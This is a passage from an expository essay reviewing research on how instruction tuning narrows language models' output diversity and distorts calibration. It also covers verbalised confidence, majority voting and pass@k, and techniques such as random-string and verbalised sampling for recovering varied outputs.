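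In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on the kinds of open-ended requests that people send. They sampled 50 replies from every model to each of 100 requests, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. They then converted the replies to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared them using a similarity score that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

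They then raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p with a fraction of 0.1, and 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8. This is a weaker test of temperature than it seems. If the software applies the temperature first, these settings keep only tokens that were originally at least 1% as probable as the top one, so when a tuned model gives one token 99.5%, every alternative is still excluded.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret because, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Among replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after allowing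 for shared topic and format, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

To avoid relying on embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how often replies shared the same idea. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. That is concentrated, but time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Nobody knows how often people would choose it if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

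Neither study measures how much of the sameness comes from tuning, because neither compares the models with their own base versions. Even base models may not be a neutral standard. According to *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 before its continuations were as varied as those in its training data. Even with equal variety, its distribution didn't match the data's.

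### What is left of the hypothesis

The hypothesis holds up best on tasks with right answers. In Karan and Du's experiments, a low temperature alone gave a base model between 62% and 88% of the improvement that reinforcement learning brought on mathematics, programming and science questions. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares Qwen3-4B with a version given further reinforcement learning. The further-trained version solved more questions when each model had 128 attempts per question at one temperature, but the original solved about as many, though not exactly the same ones, when its attempts were spread over temperatures from 0 to 1.4. On problems like these, much of the gain from training seems to come from raising the probability of answers the model could already produce.

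Tuning also often leaves the model's top choice unchanged. The base Llama models already answered 7 more often than any other number, though by a much smaller margin than the tuned models, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept nearly all of its correct first guesses after tuning. So it is a reasonable rule of thumb that tuned models favour answers that were already likely under the base model.

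Low temperature doesn't account for the whole distribution of an instruction-tuned model. Tuning increases certainty by different amounts on different prompts, and by more on the model's own text. It also changes the order of the less likely tokens and sometimes makes a new token, such as 97, the most likely. A user therefore can't recover the base model by raising the temperature.

Instruction tuning does more than scale up the logits, which is partly good news for the 80% question. Scaling keeps the replies in the same order, so a model that gives "yes" a higher probability than "probably" would still do so. Tuning can change the order and make "probably" the most likely reply.

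## Does a tuned model's probability still measure its confidence?

Even if tuning makes "probably" the most likely reply, a user may still want to know how confident a model is in a particular answer. They could look at the probability of the answer's tokens, ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model for a percentage. The first two methods are often well calibrated in base models. In tuned models they usually overstate the chance that an answer is right, but they still help tell right answers from wrong ones.

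### Measuring calibration

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the probability the model gives its top answer letter serves as its confidence. Researchers group the questions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of questions.

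Suppose a base model and a tuned model choose the same letters on 100 questions, but with different confidence. With four groups of 25, the results might be:

| Right answers | Base model's confidence | Gap (points) | Tuned model's confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 70% | 30 |
| 56% | 60% | 4 | 90% | 34 |
| 76% | 80% | 4 | 98% | 22 |
| 96% | 96% | 0 | 100% | 4 |

Both models get 67 questions right, but the base model's ECE is 2 points and the tuned model's is 22.5. The tuned model's confidence is still informative, because it is higher in the groups with more right answers. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If tuning leaves the questions in the same order of confidence, the AUROC doesn't change.

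A low ECE can also hide calibration errors, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the same group. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) therefore adds a class-wise version, which checks the probabilities of each option separately.

### Multiple-choice questions before and after tuning

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including TruthfulQA, a set based on common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with examples in the prompt.

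This depended on listing the options with letters beside them. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can therefore compare the listed answers quite well without being good at judging whether any of them is right.

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models tuned with RLHF, which at first looked very badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. On a question with two options, that temperature turns a probability of 97% into 80%.

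This is compatible with the evidence that no single temperature turns a tuned model back into its base model. A multiple-choice question involves only a few letters, so raising the temperature can't make a long text incoherent or thousands of nonsensical tokens likelier. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

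OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that tuning also made a larger model's probabilities for the answer letters a less accurate measure of its confidence. The report plots the results before and after tuning on part of a 57-subject exam called MMLU.

These plots show only GPT-4's token probabilities, though people sometimes read them as showing that it exaggerates when asked how sure it is. If a tuned model is 80% confident in B and always answers B, its probability for that letter is 100%. It will look overconfident in the plot even if it would say "80%" when asked.

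Later tests found similar overconfidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four training methods compared. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* describes notable overconfidence in one model tuned with RLHF and several tuned with DPO.

Tuning sometimes removes all information about confidence from the probability. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. A correction that uses only this number cannot separate the more doubtful of those answers from the rest. The variation among the other probabilities was still useful, since after a fitted correction GPT-4o's expected calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested.

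### Grouping free answers by meaning

When a model answers in its own words, its probability is divided among many wordings of the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this as follows:

1. They sample about ten answers to the question.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
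3. They estimate the probability of each group. The simplest way is to count its share of the samples.
4. They calculate the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy.

For example, suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over exact wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0 because all ten answers mean the same thing. Suppose we then ask ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it answers KRAS G12C (correct) eight times and KRAS G12D twice. The semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, however the model words those answers.

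Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. This means a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. All the models were chat or instruction-tuned versions, so the spread of their answers still helped predict accuracy after tuning. However, AUROC measures only ranking, and a model can rank its answers well while being badly calibrated.

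The method can't detect an error that a model makes every time, since ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. The software can also group answers incorrectly. When asked when a television service launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in different groups and so treated the model as uncertain.

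### How token training can calibrate meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They measured a model's semantic confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, and tested whether this confidence was calibrated. If it is, then among the questions where the share is 70%, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

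Pretraining doesn't score meanings, so it isn't obvious why it should produce calibration over them. Their explanation starts with a model whose semantic confidence is 70% on questions where its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the loss by about 0.03 bits per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

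Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This assumption has only partial theoretical support. To make the adjustment, the network has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written "Paris" or anything else. It therefore needs a good prediction of how likely it is to end up with each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

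This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO need not be, because the proof applies only to the ordinary next-token loss (or another proper scoring rule). Models that use chain-of-thought, reasoning step by step before answering, need not be calibrated either, because the answer depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

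Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and maths questions. The results broadly matched the predictions:

| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Tuned models | Many overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

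Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more capable ones were no better. This differs from Kadavath and colleagues' result for multiple-choice questions, where calibration improved with model size.

The clearest evidence about tuning comes from three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained with DPO was much worse. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the next-token loss and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

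A model can be underconfident after reasoning because the most common answer is right much more often than its share of the samples suggests. Suppose that 30 of 50 solutions to a maths problem reach the right number and the other 20 make various different mistakes. Semantic confidence is 60%, but if most problems look like this, the most common answer is almost always right.

The theory covers only questions similar to the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often false. Kadavath and colleagues' base models were calibrated on those questions, but the prompts listed the answer options.

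### Do tuned models say "probably"?

In 2022, it was reasonable to expect that text-davinci-002 would say "yes" every time to a claim that was 80% likely, because it wasn't competent enough to say "probably". In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) ran a relevant test on later models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini.

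They compared two numbers for each answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the answer judging only by its wording, as estimated by another language model. Confidence is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that don't contradict the first. The faithfulness of a reply that makes one claim is:

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

A flat "yes" has a decisiveness of 1. If 16 of the 20 new answers agree with it, its confidence and faithfulness are both 0.8. Adding a "probably" that readers take to mean 80% would raise the faithfulness to 1.

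When asked for a full answer of at most one sentence, none of the models hedged, but their answers varied. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, even the highest average confidence was about 0.8, so about one in five new answers contradicted the original. The 2022 expectation was therefore half right for these models, which didn't say "probably" but also didn't always give the same answer. When unsure, they behaved more like someone who flatly says "yes" in some conversations and "no" in others.

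The request for a short answer may have discouraged hedging. Yona and colleagues also told the models to express any uncertainty, and in another version gave them examples of hedging. The models then hedged some answers, but their hedging was only weakly related to their confidence. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge others that they contradicted when asked again.

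To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5 on this measure. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and the best score with them was 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on PopQA.

The score for wording unrelated to confidence depends on the wording, though Yona and colleagues treat it as 0.5. Suppose a model answered every question with a "maybe" that readers took to mean 50%. If its confidence were evenly spread between 0 and 1, it would differ from 0.5 by 0.25 on average, so the model would score 0.75, higher than every model they tested. A score of 0.70 is therefore not by itself evidence that a model hedges in the right places. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative.

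### Is the gap a category error?

Wagner and Abend apply their category-error argument to this test. They say a good predictor gives its best guess every time, even when that guess is doubtful, so the gap that Yona and colleagues report does not surprise them.

Applying the faithfulness formula to the 80% claim supports this objection. Suppose the reply being scored is "yes" or "probably":

| Policy | Decisiveness | Agreement among new answers | Faithfulness |
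|---|---|---|---|
| Sample "yes" or "no" at 80/20 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "probably" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The formula gives a perfect score to the model that always says "yes" and a lower score to the one that always says "probably", even though "probably" is the more useful reply. It treats the "probably" as unnecessary hedging because the model never changes its answer. The formula therefore fails as a definition of how a model should talk when the model is consistent but uncertain.

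The objection is much weaker for the behaviour Yona and colleagues observed. If a model states one birth date without hedging and a different one when asked again, at least one is wrong, and the model should have hedged on both. A model that always gave its best guess would not contradict itself. Disagreement between samples is therefore good evidence that the model should hedge, but agreement doesn't reliably show that it can answer confidently.

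Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.79 on tuned models would also be hard to reconcile with the strong version of the objection, that output frequencies carry no information about correctness. Wagner and Abend make the narrower claim that we shouldn't expect the two numbers to match. They see the overconfidence of tuned models as evidence for their account, since training a model to give its best answer should concentrate its outputs. The contrast between the supervised and DPO versions of Mistral fits their account and Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation equally well.

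Nakkiran and colleagues put five example questions and answers in every prompt. On Wagner and Abend's account, this should push a model towards prediction, yet base models stayed calibrated. This shows that a prompt's question-and-answer format doesn't necessarily make a base model concentrate its probability on its best guess. The result is still compatible with Wagner and Abend's framework, which allows for calibrated frequencies when the text reports known facts, as most trivia answers do.

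### Asking for a percentage

Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability. They cite Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and Tian and colleagues (2023), who found them better than estimates from token probabilities. Both findings can be true, especially if tuning has already distorted the token probabilities.

In an early check of GPT-4's forecasts, the essay *are language models good at making predictions* found that events the model called 80% likely happened about 60% to 75% of the time, and those it called 20% likely happened about 35% to 40% of the time. GPT-4 was overconfident in both directions, but its probabilities were still much better than a plain "yes" or "no". If 70% of the events in the first group happened, the expected Brier score is 0.01 worse for saying "80%" than for saying "70%", and 0.09 worse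 for saying "yes".

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) presents evidence on the other side. Dixon's method adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then converts the totals into event probabilities using a correction fitted to other examples. In his illustration, one prompt gives "urgent review" 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%, and a reworded prompt gives them 20% and 40%. The total is 60% for both prompts, and the correction might turn that into a 51% chance that the case really is urgent.

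Dixon tested two language models on text about economic and financial data and on simulations where the right probabilities were known. The corrected estimates did better than the percentages the models stated. They were mostly stable when he paraphrased the evidence, but changing its order still affected them. His results suggest that token probabilities can contain information missing from a model's stated percentage, which a developer could use with access to those probabilities and enough examples to fit the correction. They don't support reading raw token probabilities as confidence, and Dixon says that uncertainty about words is different from uncertainty about the world.

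### Can a model describe its own spread of answers?

A model that could accurately predict how its answers would vary could report this in one reply, instead of someone having to sample it 50 times. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to do something close to this. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the network to predict the label from the question alone.

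On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks, calibration was often poor. The AUROC was 0.928 for simple arithmetic, but only 0.606 for the last words of story passages and 0.624 for school maths problems. Adding story passages, arithmetic and programming to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853 for story passages and 0.752 for school maths, although the training data still included no school maths problems.

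Such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage. In early experiments, this method did not generalize much better to new tasks, so they used the extra output instead.

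Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers to school maths problems. Models that could learn this easily were also well calibrated, as the theory predicts. Learning was harder when the model would normally reason before answering, because the add-on had to predict the result of the reasoning without doing it.

A simpler option is to show the model its own samples. Kadavath and colleagues showed models five of their own answers, then asked whether one of them was true or false. The probability of "true" separated right from wrong answers better than when they showed the model only that answer, particularly for short answers. With this method the model doesn't have to predict how much its answers would vary, but generating the extra samples takes more compute.

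### Rewarding honest probabilities

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a model one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. The model can earn the maximum reward by always giving its best answer to a question with the same accurate confidence, so its response distribution can collapse completely without making its stated confidence wrong.

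Not every proper scoring rule works here. Suppose the reward used the logarithmic score instead, adding ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. A certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore do better to give a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier version avoids this, because the 50% answer earns 0.25 on average and the certainly wrong one still earns 0.

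Developers can also try to repair the token probabilities. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes a fine-tuning method for this on multiple-choice answers, and the method had the lowest ECE of the four compared. That would help a developer who can read the probabilities, but it doesn't teach a chatbot to say "probably". RLCR trains the confidence number that the model states, but it needs questions with answers that someone can check.

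### How well recent models do

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on Yona and colleagues' averaged measure. This is about the same as in 2024 and below the 0.75 a model would get by answering "maybe" to everything. The measure's bias against consistent models that hedge could explain part of the shortfall. But the leading 2025 models that Kalai and colleagues tested also answered too often when the question stated a heavy penalty for errors, and that test doesn't depend on how often a model's answers agree.

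## When is a spread of answers worth having, and how can it be recovered?

Most users want a model's best answer every time, but sometimes a model should reply differently to the same prompt. Variety can lead to a better answer, because someone can sample many attempts at a problem and then vote on them or pick one. In other cases the user wants the variety itself, as with random numbers, simulated survey answers or ideas for stories. Tuning usually narrows a model's output, which makes both uses harder.

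### Voting on the answer

A maths problem usually has one right answer and many routes to it. Self-consistency, a form of majority voting, takes advantage of this by having the model work through the problem several times at a temperature above 0 and then returning the most common final answer.

Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model reaches the right one in 60% of its samples. With five independent samples, the majority is right with probability:

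10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Now suppose a second model always gives the same answer to a given problem and gets 60% of the problems right. Its five votes on each problem are identical, so voting leaves its accuracy at 60%. The two models would score the same on a test that takes one reply per problem.

Voting can also make a model less accurate. If the right answer comes up in 40% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a majority vote over five samples is right 32% of the time. However, if the wrong answers are all different, 40% can be enough, because the right answer only has to be more common than any other.

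As the number of votes grows, the vote becomes more likely to pick the most probable final answer, which can differ from the answer in the most probable text. Suppose one solution gives the answer 41 and has a probability of 5%, while a thousand different solutions give 42 and have a probability of 0.06% each. The most probable text gives 41, but 42 has a total probability of 60% and wins the vote.

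Voting can't add evidence that the model doesn't have. For the claim with an 80% probability, a single sampled "yes" or "no" is right 68% of the time. The majority of five samples is "yes" about 94% of the time and is right about 77% of the time. With enough votes the reply is always "yes", and accuracy levels off at 80%.

### Picking from many attempts

Best-of-N sampling uses a judge instead of a vote. The model generates N replies, and a reward model, a set of software tests or a person picks the best. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and the judge is never wrong, five independent attempts will yield a right answer with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

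Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. It equals the accuracy that best-of-N would reach with a perfect judge. Tests come close to being a perfect judge for some programming tasks, but most questions have no similar check.

A model can solve more problems than another on a single attempt but fewer when both get many attempts. For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its samples and problem B in 2%, while a tuned version solves A in 90% and never solves B.

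| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both problems, 1 attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average over both problems, 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, using maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting model had already had some tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

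A model could reach the right number by luck over so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems each model had solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so low entropy explains only part of the gap. Adding a weak KL penalty during training made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising if the penalty is supposed to protect variety.

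Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more efficiently without teaching it new ones. As evidence, they show that the base model gives high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, extends the range of problems it can solve.

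The 2026 paper *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of problems. There was already some evidence for this view. In the Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier, the version with further reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original when both had 128 attempts at a single temperature. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result. It seems safest to treat the narrowing as common in the training methods they tested, not as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

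How useful a high pass@k is depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer with good tests can use a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but someone who can't check the answers is better off with the trained model.

### When the spread is the answer

In rock paper scissors, no single move is best, and the safest approach is to choose at random, a plan game theorists call a mixed strategy. A simulated survey of 1,000 people is useless if every respondent gives the most common opinion. A writer who asks for ten plots wants them to differ, even though there is no agreed target distribution for story ideas.

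Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tested whether models could match a requested distribution. They gave each model a list of options with a probability for each, asked it to choose one, and repeated this 100 times in separate conversations. They compared the model's choices with the target using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 choices, multiplied by 1,000. "With string" refers to a remedy described below.

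| | Fair coin | Coin with 30% heads | Rock, paper, scissors, equal odds | Nine options, one at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 117.3 | 60.6 | 290.3 |
| GPT-4o, with string | 4.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini | 3.3 | 86.1 | 67.1 | 61.6 |
| o4-mini, with string | 0.9 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 | 69.6 | 106.3 | 138.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with string | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 18.1 |
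| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 13.7 |

Even a proper random number generator scores above zero, because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly. DeepSeek-R1's 36.1 for the fair coin is roughly what a 76–24 split would give. GPT-4o scored 117.3 for the unfair coin in all ten runs, which is exactly the score for saying "tails" every time. It evidently did so even though the prompt asked for tails 70% of the time. Always saying "tails" is the best way to guess the toss, but it doesn't reproduce the coin's 70–30 split.

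These models date from 2024 and 2025. Misaki and Akiba also cite Meister and colleagues (2025), who show that models often can't sample from a distribution they can describe accurately. This suggests that when there are only a few options, the model should state the probabilities and ordinary software should make the draw. Wagner and Abend likewise point out that a model can report a random policy directly, so nobody has to rely on its output frequencies. Having software make the draw doesn't work for tasks such as writing a story, because the possible answers can't all be listed.

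### One opinion at a time, or all of them?

Contested questions could call for either kind of reply. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), whom Wagner and Abend discuss, distinguish several ways for a model to reflect a range of views. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in some population hold it. Under Overton pluralism, it describes the relevant positions together in one reply. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.)

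Wagner and Abend's flat-Earth example, given earlier, is a strong argument for the single reply. A model that samples opinions will sometimes tell a user that the Earth is flat, and it may add that people who disagree have been brainwashed.

Wagner and Abend argue that sampling is a mistake even when every opinion is legitimate. Suppose 55% of a population oppose compulsory voting and 45% support it. Sampled replies would match those shares across thousands of conversations, but each user would see only one side and might not learn that there was another. Wagner and Abend cite Lake and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF moves models towards single replies that combine several views.

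Sampling is most useful for simulation. A researcher testing a questionnaire needs 1,000 imaginary respondents who each hold a view, and would learn nothing useful if every one of them replied that opinions differ. Characters in a novel and opponents in a practice debate also need views of their own. Wagner and Abend's objections have less force here, because the user knows that each reply represents one person and is not asking the model what is true.

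A combined reply also requires someone to decide which positions to include and how much space to give each, which sampling avoids. If every user gets the same summary, any slant in it reaches all of them. Sampling has a similar problem, because it needs a share for each view, and the frequencies in web text are a poor substitute for a properly weighted survey. Sorensen and colleagues also list the greater weight that distributional pluralism gives to popular positions as a limitation. Still, for someone who simply asks a contested question, a summary that states roughly how many people hold each view seems clearly better than a random opinion.

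### Drawing from a random string

Misaki and Akiba's remedy has the model make its own random draw. The prompt tells it to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, a model might do this:

1. It writes "kQ7x".
2. It adds up the characters' standard numerical codes, 107 + 81 + 55 + 120 = 363.
3. It takes the remainder after dividing by 10, which is 3.
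4. It says "heads" for a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 and "tails" otherwise, so here it says "tails".

The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because adding up many characters cancels most of the bias. Suppose a model needs a fair coin and uses whether the sum is even or odd. If each character independently has a 70% chance of having an even code, the sum of n characters is even with probability:

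½ + ½ × 0.4ⁿ

This is 70% for one character, 50.5% for five and 50.005% for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind for independent characters. They also prove one for characters that depend on one another, provided that no character is ever too predictable and the model uses a suitable hash function, a more elaborate way of turning a string into a number.

The table above shows how much this helped. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the random number generator on all four tasks. Across five models and five target distributions, the only score that got worse was QwQ-32B's on a fair coin, which was already nearly perfect. Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100-game matches of rock paper scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. It scored about zero on average with the string, but lost more than it won when simply told to play randomly.

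The method also works on open-ended requests, where the string can select from a list of ideas or fill in the elements of a story one by one. On NoveltyBench, a set of requests with many good answers, Misaki and Akiba generated eight replies to each request and counted how many were distinct:

| DeepSeek-R1 | Distinct replies out of 8 | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be diverse, T = 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
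| Instruction to be diverse, T = 1 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string, T = 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

Raising the temperature to 1 gave more than half the gain in variety that the string did and a slightly higher usefulness score, so the string's advantage is much smaller here than for coins.

Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. A model may also use only the first character of its string, which brings the bias back. They don't recommend the method for questions with one right answer. The method also depends on ordinary sampling, since greedy decoding would produce the same string in every conversation. Putting a new random string in each prompt would avoid that problem. This also worked well in their tests, though less well than the model's own string when the target probabilities were uneven.

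### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose asking the model to state a distribution of answers in words. For example, the user requests five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random. To get more unusual jokes, the user can ask that each have a probability below, say, 10%.

Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety partly to what they call typicality bias among the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer typical text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as the response's real quality plus α times its log-probability under the base model. As calculated earlier, training on this reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where β is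 the strength of the KL penalty. Among equally good jokes, any positive α therefore favours the most typical one.

The test for the bias compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Increasing a response's typicality by one standard deviation raised its odds of being rated more helpful by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47, which turns an even chance into about 59%. In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more typical response in 54% to 62% of pairs.

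This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text more often, but the reason is less clear. They may prefer it because it is also clearer, and matching responses for correctness doesn't rule that out. One of the four collections used GPT-4's ratings, so the pattern there isn't direct evidence of human taste. The size of the effect on a tuned model is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

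They argue that the remedy works because a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to each prompt, and different prompts have different typical replies. If asked for one joke, the model tells a familiar one, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a varied list, which can resemble the base model's output. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the numbers were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. The method therefore recovers something like the text distribution, so it would be a poor way to choose a state fairly.

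On poems, stories and jokes, verbalised sampling produced replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests, measured by how dissimilar their embeddings were. Zhang and colleagues also followed one 70-billion-parameter model through its tuning. After preference training, its poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity when requested directly and 66.8% with verbalised sampling. When asked directly for a story starting "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalised sampling, the stories were about an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

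Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of replies were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One reply per request | List of replies | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

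The plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but little of it for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favourable results for adding probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers per question, a prompt asking for all the answers covered 92.4% of the possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to that prompt raised Llama's coverage to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%. The original verbalised sampling prompt covered less than the plain request with both models, at 89.3% and 77.6%. So the probabilities seem to help more with creative writing than with listing facts.

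Variety obtained this way can also lead to better answers. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths problems each, then trained smaller models on them. Training on the repetitive problems produced by direct requests lowered average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%. Accuracy was 34.3% after training on problems from plain lists and 36.1% after training on problems from verbalised sampling.

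Generating five replies to use one takes more time and tokens. Quality also fell somewhat with smaller models, while larger models gained more variety.

### Training on a spread, or going back to the base model

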